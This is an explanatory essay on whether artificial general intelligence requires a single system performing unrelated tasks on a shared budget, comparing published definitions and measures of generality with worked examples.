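# Does artificial general intelligence require one system that performs many unrelated tasks on a shared budget?

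## What would it mean for one system to be general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can do. A translation program or a chess engine may be excellent at its own job and useless at any other. The engineers' association IEEE, in *Artificial general intelligence*, contrasts AGI with such "narrow" systems and describes it as a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks. IEEE adds that no agreed test for AGI exists, and that researchers still dispute whether it needs a body or must learn from as few examples as people do.

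The contrast with narrow systems doesn't settle whether a general system must be a single program. A company could cover a hundred tasks with a hundred separate programs or with one program that learned them all, and its customers might never notice the difference. Whether both count as general depends on which of several requirements we include in the word "general".

In this field, a task is a job with an input, a desired output and a way to score the result, such as choosing a move in a chess position or transcribing a recording. A specialist is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A generalist is a system that learned many different tasks with the same weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the network behaves. A generalist is not necessarily an AGI, because it may do all of its tasks badly.

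### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research wanted general machines from the start. Mitchell (2024) recalls two of their forecasts. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

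Nobody built such a machine, and the field turned to smaller problems. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online history that is still updated, dates this turn to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original goal. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent within one area of expertise. Nilsson expected general programs to return and to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

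IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, became the standard example of a capable system that lacked generality. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. They made a similar complaint about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Adapting Watson's technology to insurance or call centres would take so much reprogramming that they compared it to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

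The earliest known use of the term AGI also dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human brains in work that ranges from running a mine to piloting an airplane. That wording fits a single machine that does all of these jobs, but it applies almost as well to a group of machines that share one design and each do a different job.

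Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and the term spread from another source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. The editors preferred it to "strong AI" because that name implied that a machine like Deep Blue was "weak", which seemed insulting, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel was never fully happy with "general" either, since every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others. Wang dates the book to 2006, and a workshop that year drew about forty researchers.

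In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, argued that solving narrow problems one at a time contributes less to real AI than most of the field assumed, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They cited cognitive theory and practical experience but no experiment, and conceded that none of the approaches in their book had yet been very successful. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, heard the new term "artificial general intelligence" as "a pejorative" that dismissed everyone else's work as frivolous. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Bryson pointed out that many of the narrow projects, including game-playing, later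 helped advance the whole field. This counts against the claim that narrow work contributes little, but it doesn't settle whether a collection of finished narrow systems would itself be general.

### Four requirements in one word

Adams and colleagues adapted a list by John Laird and Robert Wray to set out what AGI researchers should require of their systems. The list includes these conditions: tasks can be complex, diverse and novel; nobody has to reprogram the agent for new tasks; the agent's computational resources are limited; and the agent's existence is long-term and continual. A system can meet any one of these demands while failing the rest.

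*Breadth* is the range of different tasks a system can perform to a stated standard. The definition needs a standard because otherwise a program that prints random answers would count as able to do every multiple-choice test.

*Unity* is the requirement that one system, rather than several separate ones, performs the tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted an AGI to use its general and specialised abilities together "in a unified way". Peter Voss, another contributor to their book, proposed in *Essentials of general intelligence* that general intelligence consists of a limited number of distinct but highly integrated components. These writers therefore allowed a unified system to have parts. Wang sorts the field's projects into those that build separate functions and then connect them, those that design the overall architecture before its modules, and those that extend a single core technique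 step by step. All three approaches are meant to produce one system, but it is hard to say when connected parts count as one.

*Shared budget* means a limited stock of something that all the tasks must draw on. The stock may be any of these:

- **Parameters**, another word for the weights. A network has a fixed number of them, and whatever it learns has to fit.
- **Training data and training computation**, which developers spend before anyone uses the system. An hour of training on chess is an hour not spent on translation.
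- **Computation per answer**, which the system spends afresh on every request.
- **Memory**, meaning what the system can hold while it works or keep from one job to the next.
- **Time**, by the clock or the calendar.
- **Money**, which buys most of the others and lets a developer trade one for another.

Some researchers have treated scarcity as part of what intelligence is. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the field should build general-purpose systems that can work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Others treat scarcity as an external constraint that any general system will face. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reports broad agreement that no real system, including a person, can have unlimited generality in finite space and time. The two positions differ on a hypothetical machine with unlimited resources. Such a machine would get no credit under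 Wang's criterion for coping with scarcity, but Goertzel's observation gives no reason to call it less than general.

*Common body* means one physical or running agent that must serve all its tasks and cannot do them all at once. Minsky assumed one in his 1970 list, because a machine cannot grease a car and throw a punch with the same arm at the same time. Mitchell notes that definitions of AGI later narrowed to "cognitive tasks", after researchers found chess far easier to automate than laundry or plumbing. Dropping the physical tasks does not entirely remove the requirement, because a program that works through one queue of jobs still has to choose what to do next. Unlike a person, though, a program can be copied to avoid that choice. Gubrud noted in 1997 that its owners can make copies without a twenty-year education, in numbers that only manufacturing limits.

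### Four grades of "one system"

A system can be unified to different degrees, depending on what has to stay the same from task to task. The least demanding standard requires only the same *learning algorithm*, the procedure that turns experience into skill. The clearest example is DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, which learned to play 49 video games from little more than the screen images, the score and the number of actions available in each game. It used the same network design, settings and learning procedure for every game. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented the work as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could master a wide variety of challenging tasks in this way.

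The researchers marked each game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional human games tester gets 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

If random play earns 100 points in some game, the tester 1,100 and the agent 850, the agent's mark is 75%. Breadth can then be measured by counting the games in which the agent's mark exceeds a chosen threshold. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, and the one that had learned *Breakout* had learned nothing about *Pong*, so only the training procedure was "general purpose", not any of the networks it produced.

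A stricter grade requires the same *weights*, so that one network holds all the skills. DeepMind's later system Gato met this grade by playing Atari games, captioning images and moving a robot arm with one network. Stricter again is the same *running instance with one memory*. A chatbot company typically runs many copies of the same weights at once, and when one copy reads a customer's contract, the copy drafting someone else's tax letter doesn't learn what the contract says. A single instance with one memory would still have Monday's contract in memory when it drafted Tuesday's letter. The entry about long-term and continual existence in Adams and colleagues' list points to this grade. The strictest grade requires the same *body*, with one set of sensors and limbs for everything, and an ordinary person meets all four grades.

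A system can partly meet the third grade without meeting the second. For example, several specialists with different weights could read and write one common memory. A system can also count as "the same" while it changes. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks, but Adams and colleagues loosened this to let a system reorganise itself, even dramatically, provided that the agent makes the changes without a programmer's intervention.

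### When are two tasks unrelated?

Tasks can be unrelated in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, they differ only on the surface. Playing office politics and telling a joke, for example, both depend on guessing what other people know and expect, so practice at one may well help with the other, an effect researchers call *transfer*. Tasks that are unrelated in the strong sense share no structure that a learner could use.

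We can quantify the difference with telephone directories. Suppose a thousand people in one city have seven-digit numbers that the telephone company picked at random. Storing one number takes about 23.25 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten million), so the whole list takes about 23,250, leaving the names aside. A second city with its own thousand random numbers needs another 23,250. No learning method can reliably fit both lists into much less than 46,500 bits, because neither list helps predict the other. A system with room for only 23,250 can keep more of one list only by losing some of the other. Now suppose instead that each number in the second list is the matching number in the first plus one. The lists still look unrelated to a casual reader, but a system that has found the rule can store both in barely more space than one.

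Losses from sharing are called *interference*, which means that learning or doing one task worsens performance on another. Crowded storage is one cause, but there are others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension. Young children learn fast and flexibly, for example, but the same rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects similar limits in machines and concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Her example supports a weaker conclusion, that one system is unlikely to be the best at everything at once.

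It is therefore unclear why general intelligence should require one system to perform unrelated tasks on a shared budget. If the tasks are unrelated in the strong sense, putting them into one set of weights seems to bring only disadvantages, and separate networks of the same total size could do at least as well. If sharing weights improves performance, the tasks were not unrelated in that sense.

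Whether unrelated tasks can share a budget depends partly on the kind of budget. The two random directories cannot share storage, but one clerk can look up numbers for both cities as long as the calls do not all come at once, and one clerk costs less than two. Processors and working hours can be shared in the same way because they become free again after each job, while weights that hold one city's numbers stay occupied.

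### Two systems with the same scores

Two products could cover the same ten tasks, including chess, translation into French and reading X-rays, and get exactly the same score on each. System A consists of ten specialist programs and a router, which sends each request to the right program. System B is one network that learned all ten tasks.

Systems A and B are equally broad by any standard applied to those scores, but they differ in unity. Only System B uses the same weights for every task. System A could still meet the lowest grade if its makers trained all ten specialists with one algorithm, as DeepMind did with its Atari players. Either system could keep a single memory and run inside a single robot.

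Suppose each of System A's ten specialists has one billion weights. System A then stores ten billion weights and, ignoring the dispatcher, uses one billion of them on any request. If System B also has ten billion weights and uses all of them every time, it takes up the same storage and needs roughly ten times the computation per answer. If System B has only one billion weights, it needs a tenth of the storage and about the same computation per answer as System A. So a buyer can't tell which product is cheaper to run just from knowing that System B shares its weights between tasks.

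A buyer also can't tell from the ten scores how either system would handle a job that needs two of the skills together, such as explaining a chess position in French. System A's dispatcher would have to pick one specialist or find a way to split the work between two. System B has both skills in one network, but it learned them as separate tasks and may never have had to combine them.

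## Which definitions of AGI require breadth, one system or a limited budget?

Whether System A and System B should be classified the same way depends on the definition of AGI. Nearly all published definitions require a wide range of tasks. Many are vague about whether one system must perform them all, and almost none limits the budget for performing them.

### Definitions that count tasks

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's description of the test and his sample of 22 jobs from an American employment listing, including paralegal, geographer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper.

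If machines can do 11 of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's employment test, the score is 50%, whether one machine does all 11 or 11 machines do one each. The test therefore requires breadth but not a single system. Jobs such as roofing and dishwashing require a body, but a different robot could do each. The test also sets no limit on cost, so a robot that washes dishes acceptably counts however expensive it is to run. Nilsson recommended reaching the goal by building general-purpose systems that people could teach any job, rather than a special-purpose program for each, but the test doesn't require this.

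The most quoted definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" is ambiguous. The definition could require each system to outperform humans at most of this work by itself, or it could allow a group of specialized systems to do so together, provided that the group is autonomous enough to run without a person assigning the jobs.

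"Most" is ambiguous too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the Charter doesn't define the word or specify which tasks qualify. Suppose that desk work earns 60% of all wages in some country but takes up 40% of working hours. A system that outperforms people at all desk work but can't do physical work does most of the valuable work if we count wages, and less than half if we count hours. So whether an AGI needs a body can depend on which unit we choose.

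Hanna and Bender also mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI used a much more exact measure of AGI, $100 billion in profit. That measure includes none of the four requirements, since one specialized system could meet it if it were profitable enough.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) include this wording among the definitions they criticise in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The singular "a system" implies one system, at least grammatically, and the word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as roofing.

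Other researchers have deliberately left physical abilities or cost out of their definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It reserves a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more affordably than people. Morris and colleagues, whose scheme *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, hold that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not a precondition for it. Some forecasters use the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for systems that could automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", so a system could still qualify if it needed an enormous amount of energy for each task.

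### Definitions that measure learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging intelligence by finished skills, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building knowledge into the system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. With unlimited practice data, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one could master a video game. Chollet's examples include OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days of the public being able to play against it.

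Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. The *scope* is the set of valued tasks that the system can learn to do well enough. For each task in the scope, the central quantity is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures all three terms against the solution, meaning the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner contains before it practises. *Experience* is the relevant information in each step of practice that is still new to the learner, added up over all the steps and divided by the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs the same lesson four times, the lesson counts four times.

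*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that would still be missing if we had both the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that gets every practice example right. It is high when that program is a poor guide to new cases. In Chollet's example, the learner has to label points on a line and sees in practice that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it fails on the test point −0.1, which should be labelled "true".

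For example, suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A quick novice starts with 100 of those bits and learns the other 900 through practice. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, the novice's ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A slow learner with the same start needs so many repetitions that its experience adds up to 3,900 bits, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.125. A veteran starts with 900 bits and needs only 100 more. Because at most a tenth of the solution is missing at the start, the veteran's generalisation difficulty is at most 0.1, and its ratio is at most 0.1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1.

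On the first morning the veteran is much closer to being able to do the job, but the novice's ratio is at least five times as high. The same holds across many tasks, because Chollet's full formula averages these ratios over the scope, weighting each by the task's value, the skill level it demands and the chance that the learner reaches that level. A system can therefore score well even if it starts with hardly any of the skills in the scope, while one that starts with all of them scores badly.

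Chollet's definition requires breadth only if the chosen scope is broad. The formula averages over the tasks in that scope, so adding more tasks doesn't by itself raise the score, and a system that learns board games quickly and everything else badly could score very well over board games. Chollet therefore compares systems only over a scope they share, and reserves "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience, while conceding that this is general only "in a limited sense".

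Chollet's definition requires one learner, but the skills can be in separate programs. He distinguishes the learner from the "skill programs" it produces, and attributes intelligence only to the learner. In DeepMind's DQN, the training procedure is the learner and each finished Atari network is a skill program. Chollet's formula would score only the training procedure, so it wouldn't matter that the networks share no weights.

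Chollet's definition also has no shared budget. Its formula penalizes the use of data, but separately for each task. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the learner starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, so what it learned about chess neither helps with French nor takes up room that French needs. He notes that the framework could be extended to learners that carry knowledge between tasks, and could also penalize computation, time or energy, but he left both out of the basic definition.

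*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), gives nearly the opposite condition. It describes AGI systems as models that accomplish diverse and complex cognitive tasks "without the need for additional training". Chollet's novice fails that condition, and the veteran comes much closer to meeting it. Yet the survey also reports almost unanimous agreement that an AGI can learn, can apply its knowledge in entirely different contexts, and accumulates information in memory for future tasks. The point about memory implies some unity, since separate programs with separate memories couldn't reuse each other's knowledge. The survey also lists embodiment among the problems that language models must overcome to reach human-level general intelligence.

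Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, go further and deny that intelligence comes from breadth. In their view, a system is intelligent only if it generates new concepts, reconciles them into a coherent set of reasons, and keeps one identity over time, and breadth grows out of these abilities. They give the example of a student who says today that the Earth is round and tomorrow that it is flat, and can't explain the change. We wouldn't credit the student with understanding, however many other questions the student got right. This requirement is stricter than the grade of unity that calls for one running instance with one memory, because the system must also be able to account for its changes of mind. Their argument is philosophical. It gives a reason to value continuity, but it doesn't show that a system without it would do worse at any particular range of tasks.

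### Two ways to sort the definitions

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) groups definitions of AGI into four families. *Task-breadth* definitions depend on whether a system can perform any intellectual task that a person can. *Task-transfer* definitions depend on whether it can learn any such task from a reasonable amount of experience. *Capability-ensemble* definitions depend on whether it has each of a list of abilities, such as planning, memory and social understanding. *Unifying-mechanism* definitions are based on a single source of all the abilities, such as a model of the world or a learner that improves itself.

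Kriuk finds a weakness in every family of definitions. A very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to satisfying a task-breadth definition without having what its proponents wanted, and such definitions count outputs but not the resources used to produce them. Task-transfer definitions depend on what we accept as learning, and it is unclear whether a model that follows a new instruction in its prompt has learned something. Lists of capabilities are never complete, and a set of narrow abilities isn't obviously the same thing as general intelligence. The proposed unifying mechanisms are often impossible to compute or verify. Only the unifying-mechanism definitions have unity built in, and Kriuk considers them the furthest from engineering.

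Goldfeder and colleagues instead sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One is whether the AI can *do* tasks out of the box or can *learn* them. The other is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The Charter's definition falls under doing the important things that humans do. Hassabis's falls under doing anything humans can do, at least for cognitive tasks, and Chollet's under learning to do the same. Goldfeder and colleagues read Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments" as requiring strong ability at anything computable.

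These axes are useful because they separate disagreements that people often confuse. Two people can agree that the scope of AGI includes plumbing but disagree about whether it must have mastered plumbing or only be able to learn it. Neither axis measures how many systems share the work, so System A and System B occupy the same position on both if they perform the same tasks and are equally able to learn new ones.

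Goldfeder and colleagues also test whether definitions are feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and conclude that every prominent one fails at least one test. They call it infeasible to require that an AGI do literally anything, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They therefore use a limited budget as a reason to reject a definition, not as a condition an AGI must work under. Their argument is weaker when they call definitions that use people as the standard inconsistent because people are not truly general. That is a contradiction only if "general" means "able to do everything", and a researcher could instead use it to mean "about as broad as a person".

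Kriuk proposes counting a cost that the other definitions ignore, which is the work people do to set up a system for each task. The proposal concerns a stage that Kriuk places before AGI, but it bears on our two products. Its "adaptivity index" is

(1 − settings people must choose ÷ settings a hand-tuned specialist needs) × relative performance

where relative performance compares the system with that specialist. If engineers choose 50 settings by hand for each specialist in System A, and 50 is the normal number, the index is (1 − 50/50) × 1 = 0, however good the results. If System B takes on new tasks with no manual settings and reaches 95% of the specialists' performance, its index is 0.95. System A could catch up without merging its networks, though. Its makers would need an automatic procedure that configures a new specialist for each new task. The index therefore rewards independence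 from human engineers, which either design could have.

### Does the term need a definition?

Some critics think refining these definitions is a mistake. Hanna and Bender regard AGI as a vague label whose definitions mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They advise asking which social or political problems a person wants to hide when that person talks about the promise or threat of AGI. Their criticism may well explain why a company prefers one wording to another, but it doesn't show that the wordings lack content. For example, anyone could check Nilsson's test job by job, regardless of who would benefit from the result.

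*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more formal objection to the phrase "human-level intelligence". The phrase specifies no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities into a total, and no fixed budget of resources for comparing performance. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is at human level. The objection is sound, but a definition can meet it by stipulating what is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues do some of this when they name a well-educated adult as the standard. The stipulations are partly arbitrary, and different ones can change whether a machine qualifies, but the resulting definition is coherent.

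The broadest case against AGI as a goal comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, and that researchers run up a "generality debt" when they rely on the flexibility of their tools to put off deciding what the tools are for. They list eight things that "generality" has meant in machine learning:

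- performing a variety of tasks;
- being trainable for any task, as opposed to performing many predefined ones;
- coping with data that the system did not meet in training;
- handling varied kinds of input and output;
- performing in ways that surprise people;
- pursuing a variety of goals;
- accepting problems in a general language;
- having a general internal representation.

Most items on the critics' list are kinds of breadth. A general internal representation comes closest to requiring one system, because it suggests one way of encoding many subjects. The list doesn't include a shared budget or a common body, and neither do the definitions the critics object to.

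Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They take seriously the reply that better definitions would solve the problem, and acknowledge that Morris and colleagues have already separated some of the disagreements that older accounts conflated. They concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps, but they still reject it as a goal. This is partly because people usually want AGI to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and partly because the word now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

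Others accept that the term is vague but argue that vague terms can still guide research. Chollet offered skill-acquisition efficiency in roughly this spirit, as a useful "North Star" rather than the one true definition. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the same defence of definitions that misuse the word "general", and answer that semantics matter a great deal when the term names the end goal of a whole field.

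Both sides have a point, because they have different uses for a definition in mind. A laboratory can work towards "more general" systems with only a rough idea of what that means, but nobody can say whether System A is an AGI without deciding whether an AGI can be a collection of systems.

### Which definitions would accept System A?

Systems A and B cover ten tasks each, too few to meet any of these definitions. This section therefore considers hypothetical larger versions of both, with the same designs, that cover everything a given definition requires and have robots attached for physical work.

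| Definition | Breadth | One system | Shared budget | Common body | Does System A count? | Does System B count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Yes: paid jobs | No | No | No, though some jobs need a body | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter | Yes: most economically valuable work | Unclear | No | No | Yes, if systems may divide the work | Yes |
| Hassabis's wording | Yes: nearly all human cognitive tasks | Yes | No | No | Only if router and specialists form one system | Yes |
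| *A Definition of AGI* | Yes: the range of a well-educated adult | Implied | No | No | Only if router and specialists form one system | Yes |
| Chollet | Yes: in what the system can learn | One learner, but separate skill programs | No: data counted task by task | No | Depends on the learner behind it | Depends on the learner behind it |
| Mumuni and Mumuni | Yes: diverse cognitive tasks | Partly: knowledge reused across tasks | No | Embodiment, but not clearly one body | Only with memory that its specialists share | Only with lasting memory |
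| Unifying-mechanism definitions | Expected to follow from the mechanism | Yes | No | No | Not if its makers built it piece by piece | Yes, if one mechanism produces all its skills |
| Wang and Ji | Expected to follow from depth | Yes: one identity over time | No | No | Not as described | Only if it also meets their three conditions |

System A passes Nilsson's test outright, and it meets the Charter's definition if we read the plural there as we do in the sentence about bees. For the definitions from Hassabis and from Hendrycks and colleagues, the answer depends on whether a router and its specialists count as one system. Neither definition mentions weights, so a reader who takes "a system" to mean a company's whole product could accept System A, while a reader who takes it to mean a single network would accept only System B.

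Chollet's definition rates the process that produces skills, so it doesn't rate either system as a finished product. If engineers wrote every specialist in System A by hand, the intelligence would be theirs, but a single learner that produced the same specialists from a little practice on each task would score highly. The same applies to System B, because a network that has stopped learning is also only a skill program.

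The unifying-mechanism definitions and Wang and Ji's account come closest to accepting only System B, but System B would need more than its test scores to qualify. It would also need the right mechanism, or a continuing identity that can give reasons for what it does. No definition in the table would exclude System A for storing ten times as many weights as System B.

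## How can breadth be measured separately from skill?

A definition that requires breadth is of little use without a way to measure breadth. The number of tasks a system can do depends on how well we require it to do them, and a single overall score can rise either because the system does more things or because it does the same things better. Whether a system that is very strong in some areas and very weak in others counts as general therefore depends on how the measure combines breadth and skill.

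### Adding up every computable task

The most ambitious measure includes every task that a computer could pose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
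- **μ** is an environment, such as a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards define the goal.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
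- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's "universal intelligence".

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

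Under this formula, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that only records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it can exploit some pattern in almost every environment.

Breadth raises an agent's score under the formula, but the score doesn't separate breadth from skill. An agent that earns the full reward in one 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, and so does an agent that earns half the reward in each of two such environments and nothing elsewhere. The formula also places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so a router with ten specialists counts as one agent, just as a single network does.

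Legg and Hutter's measure also has no term for the agent's own computation, memory or energy. They left these out deliberately and call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They still consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, and their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data.

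Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. The weights also depend on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the shortest descriptions, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines but concede that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the formula needs another basis for weighting some tasks more than others.

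### Sorting tasks by difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) score an agent's capability and generality separately. *Capability* measures how far up the scale of difficulty the agent gets. *Generality* measures how consistently it solves the tasks below that point. By their definition, a fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

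To calculate the two numbers, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, and plot it against h. Then:

- capability = the area under the curve ψ(h)
- spread = √(2M − capability²), where M is the area under the curve h × ψ(h)
- generality = 1 ÷ spread

Here is how the formulas rate three imaginary agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
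|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| No task below difficulty 5, every task above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three agents have the same capability, and if the tasks are spread evenly over the scale, they also have the same average score. The second agent might be a specialist that has mastered half the subjects and knows nothing about the rest. The measure detects this patchiness without anyone dividing the tasks into subjects.

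Accounting for task difficulty can reverse a judgement of generality based on how much an agent's scores vary. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets some credit on every task, while the second fails two of them completely. But the second agent fails only hard tasks and does consistently well on the easy ones, whereas the first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it gets every problem in one subject wrong.

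The researchers also applied the measure to real test results. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fitted their pattern but failed easy series that followed a different one. In a maze test with 496 people, capability and generality had a correlation of only 0.03 (after rescaling generality to run from −1 to 1), so measuring generality added information that capability did not provide.

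The results depend heavily on how we measure difficulty. The team compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When a flower counted as difficult because the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, a neural network had the highest capability. When difficulty meant the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a simpler method called a linear discriminant had the highest capability, and a different program was the most general.

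The measure also covers only the tasks in the test. A program could be perfectly general over letter series and unable to do anything else. An assistant that handled every trivial request and no others would have very high generality with almost no capability. So the metric separates consistency from skill, but someone still has to decide how wide a range of tasks to test.

### Levels and profiles

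*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) treats skill and breadth as two dimensions of a table. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and the highest level is "Superhuman". For English writing, for example, the comparison is only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

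Each level has a narrow column and a general one. The general column requires ability across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly appears as Expert Narrow AI. The September 2023 version of ChatGPT appears as Emerging AGI because it was competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

A system needs to reach the required level on only "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose there are 100 such tasks, and a system matches the median skilled adult on 60 but can't do the other 40 at all. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half and the 60 include the abilities that Morris and colleagues treat as prerequisites, such as learning new tasks.

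Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list generality as one of four properties of AI agents, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. According to *Defining AI Agents*, they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, and they propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The objection is fair because, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, their table records only whether a system is narrow or general. A program with two clearly scoped tasks and one with fifty could both be classed as narrow.

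A graded scale would distinguish those programs, but how we count tasks would then matter more. A program that translates between any two of ten languages performs one task if we count translation as a single task, and 90 if we count each language pair in each direction. We have to choose how to count tasks before assigning a level.

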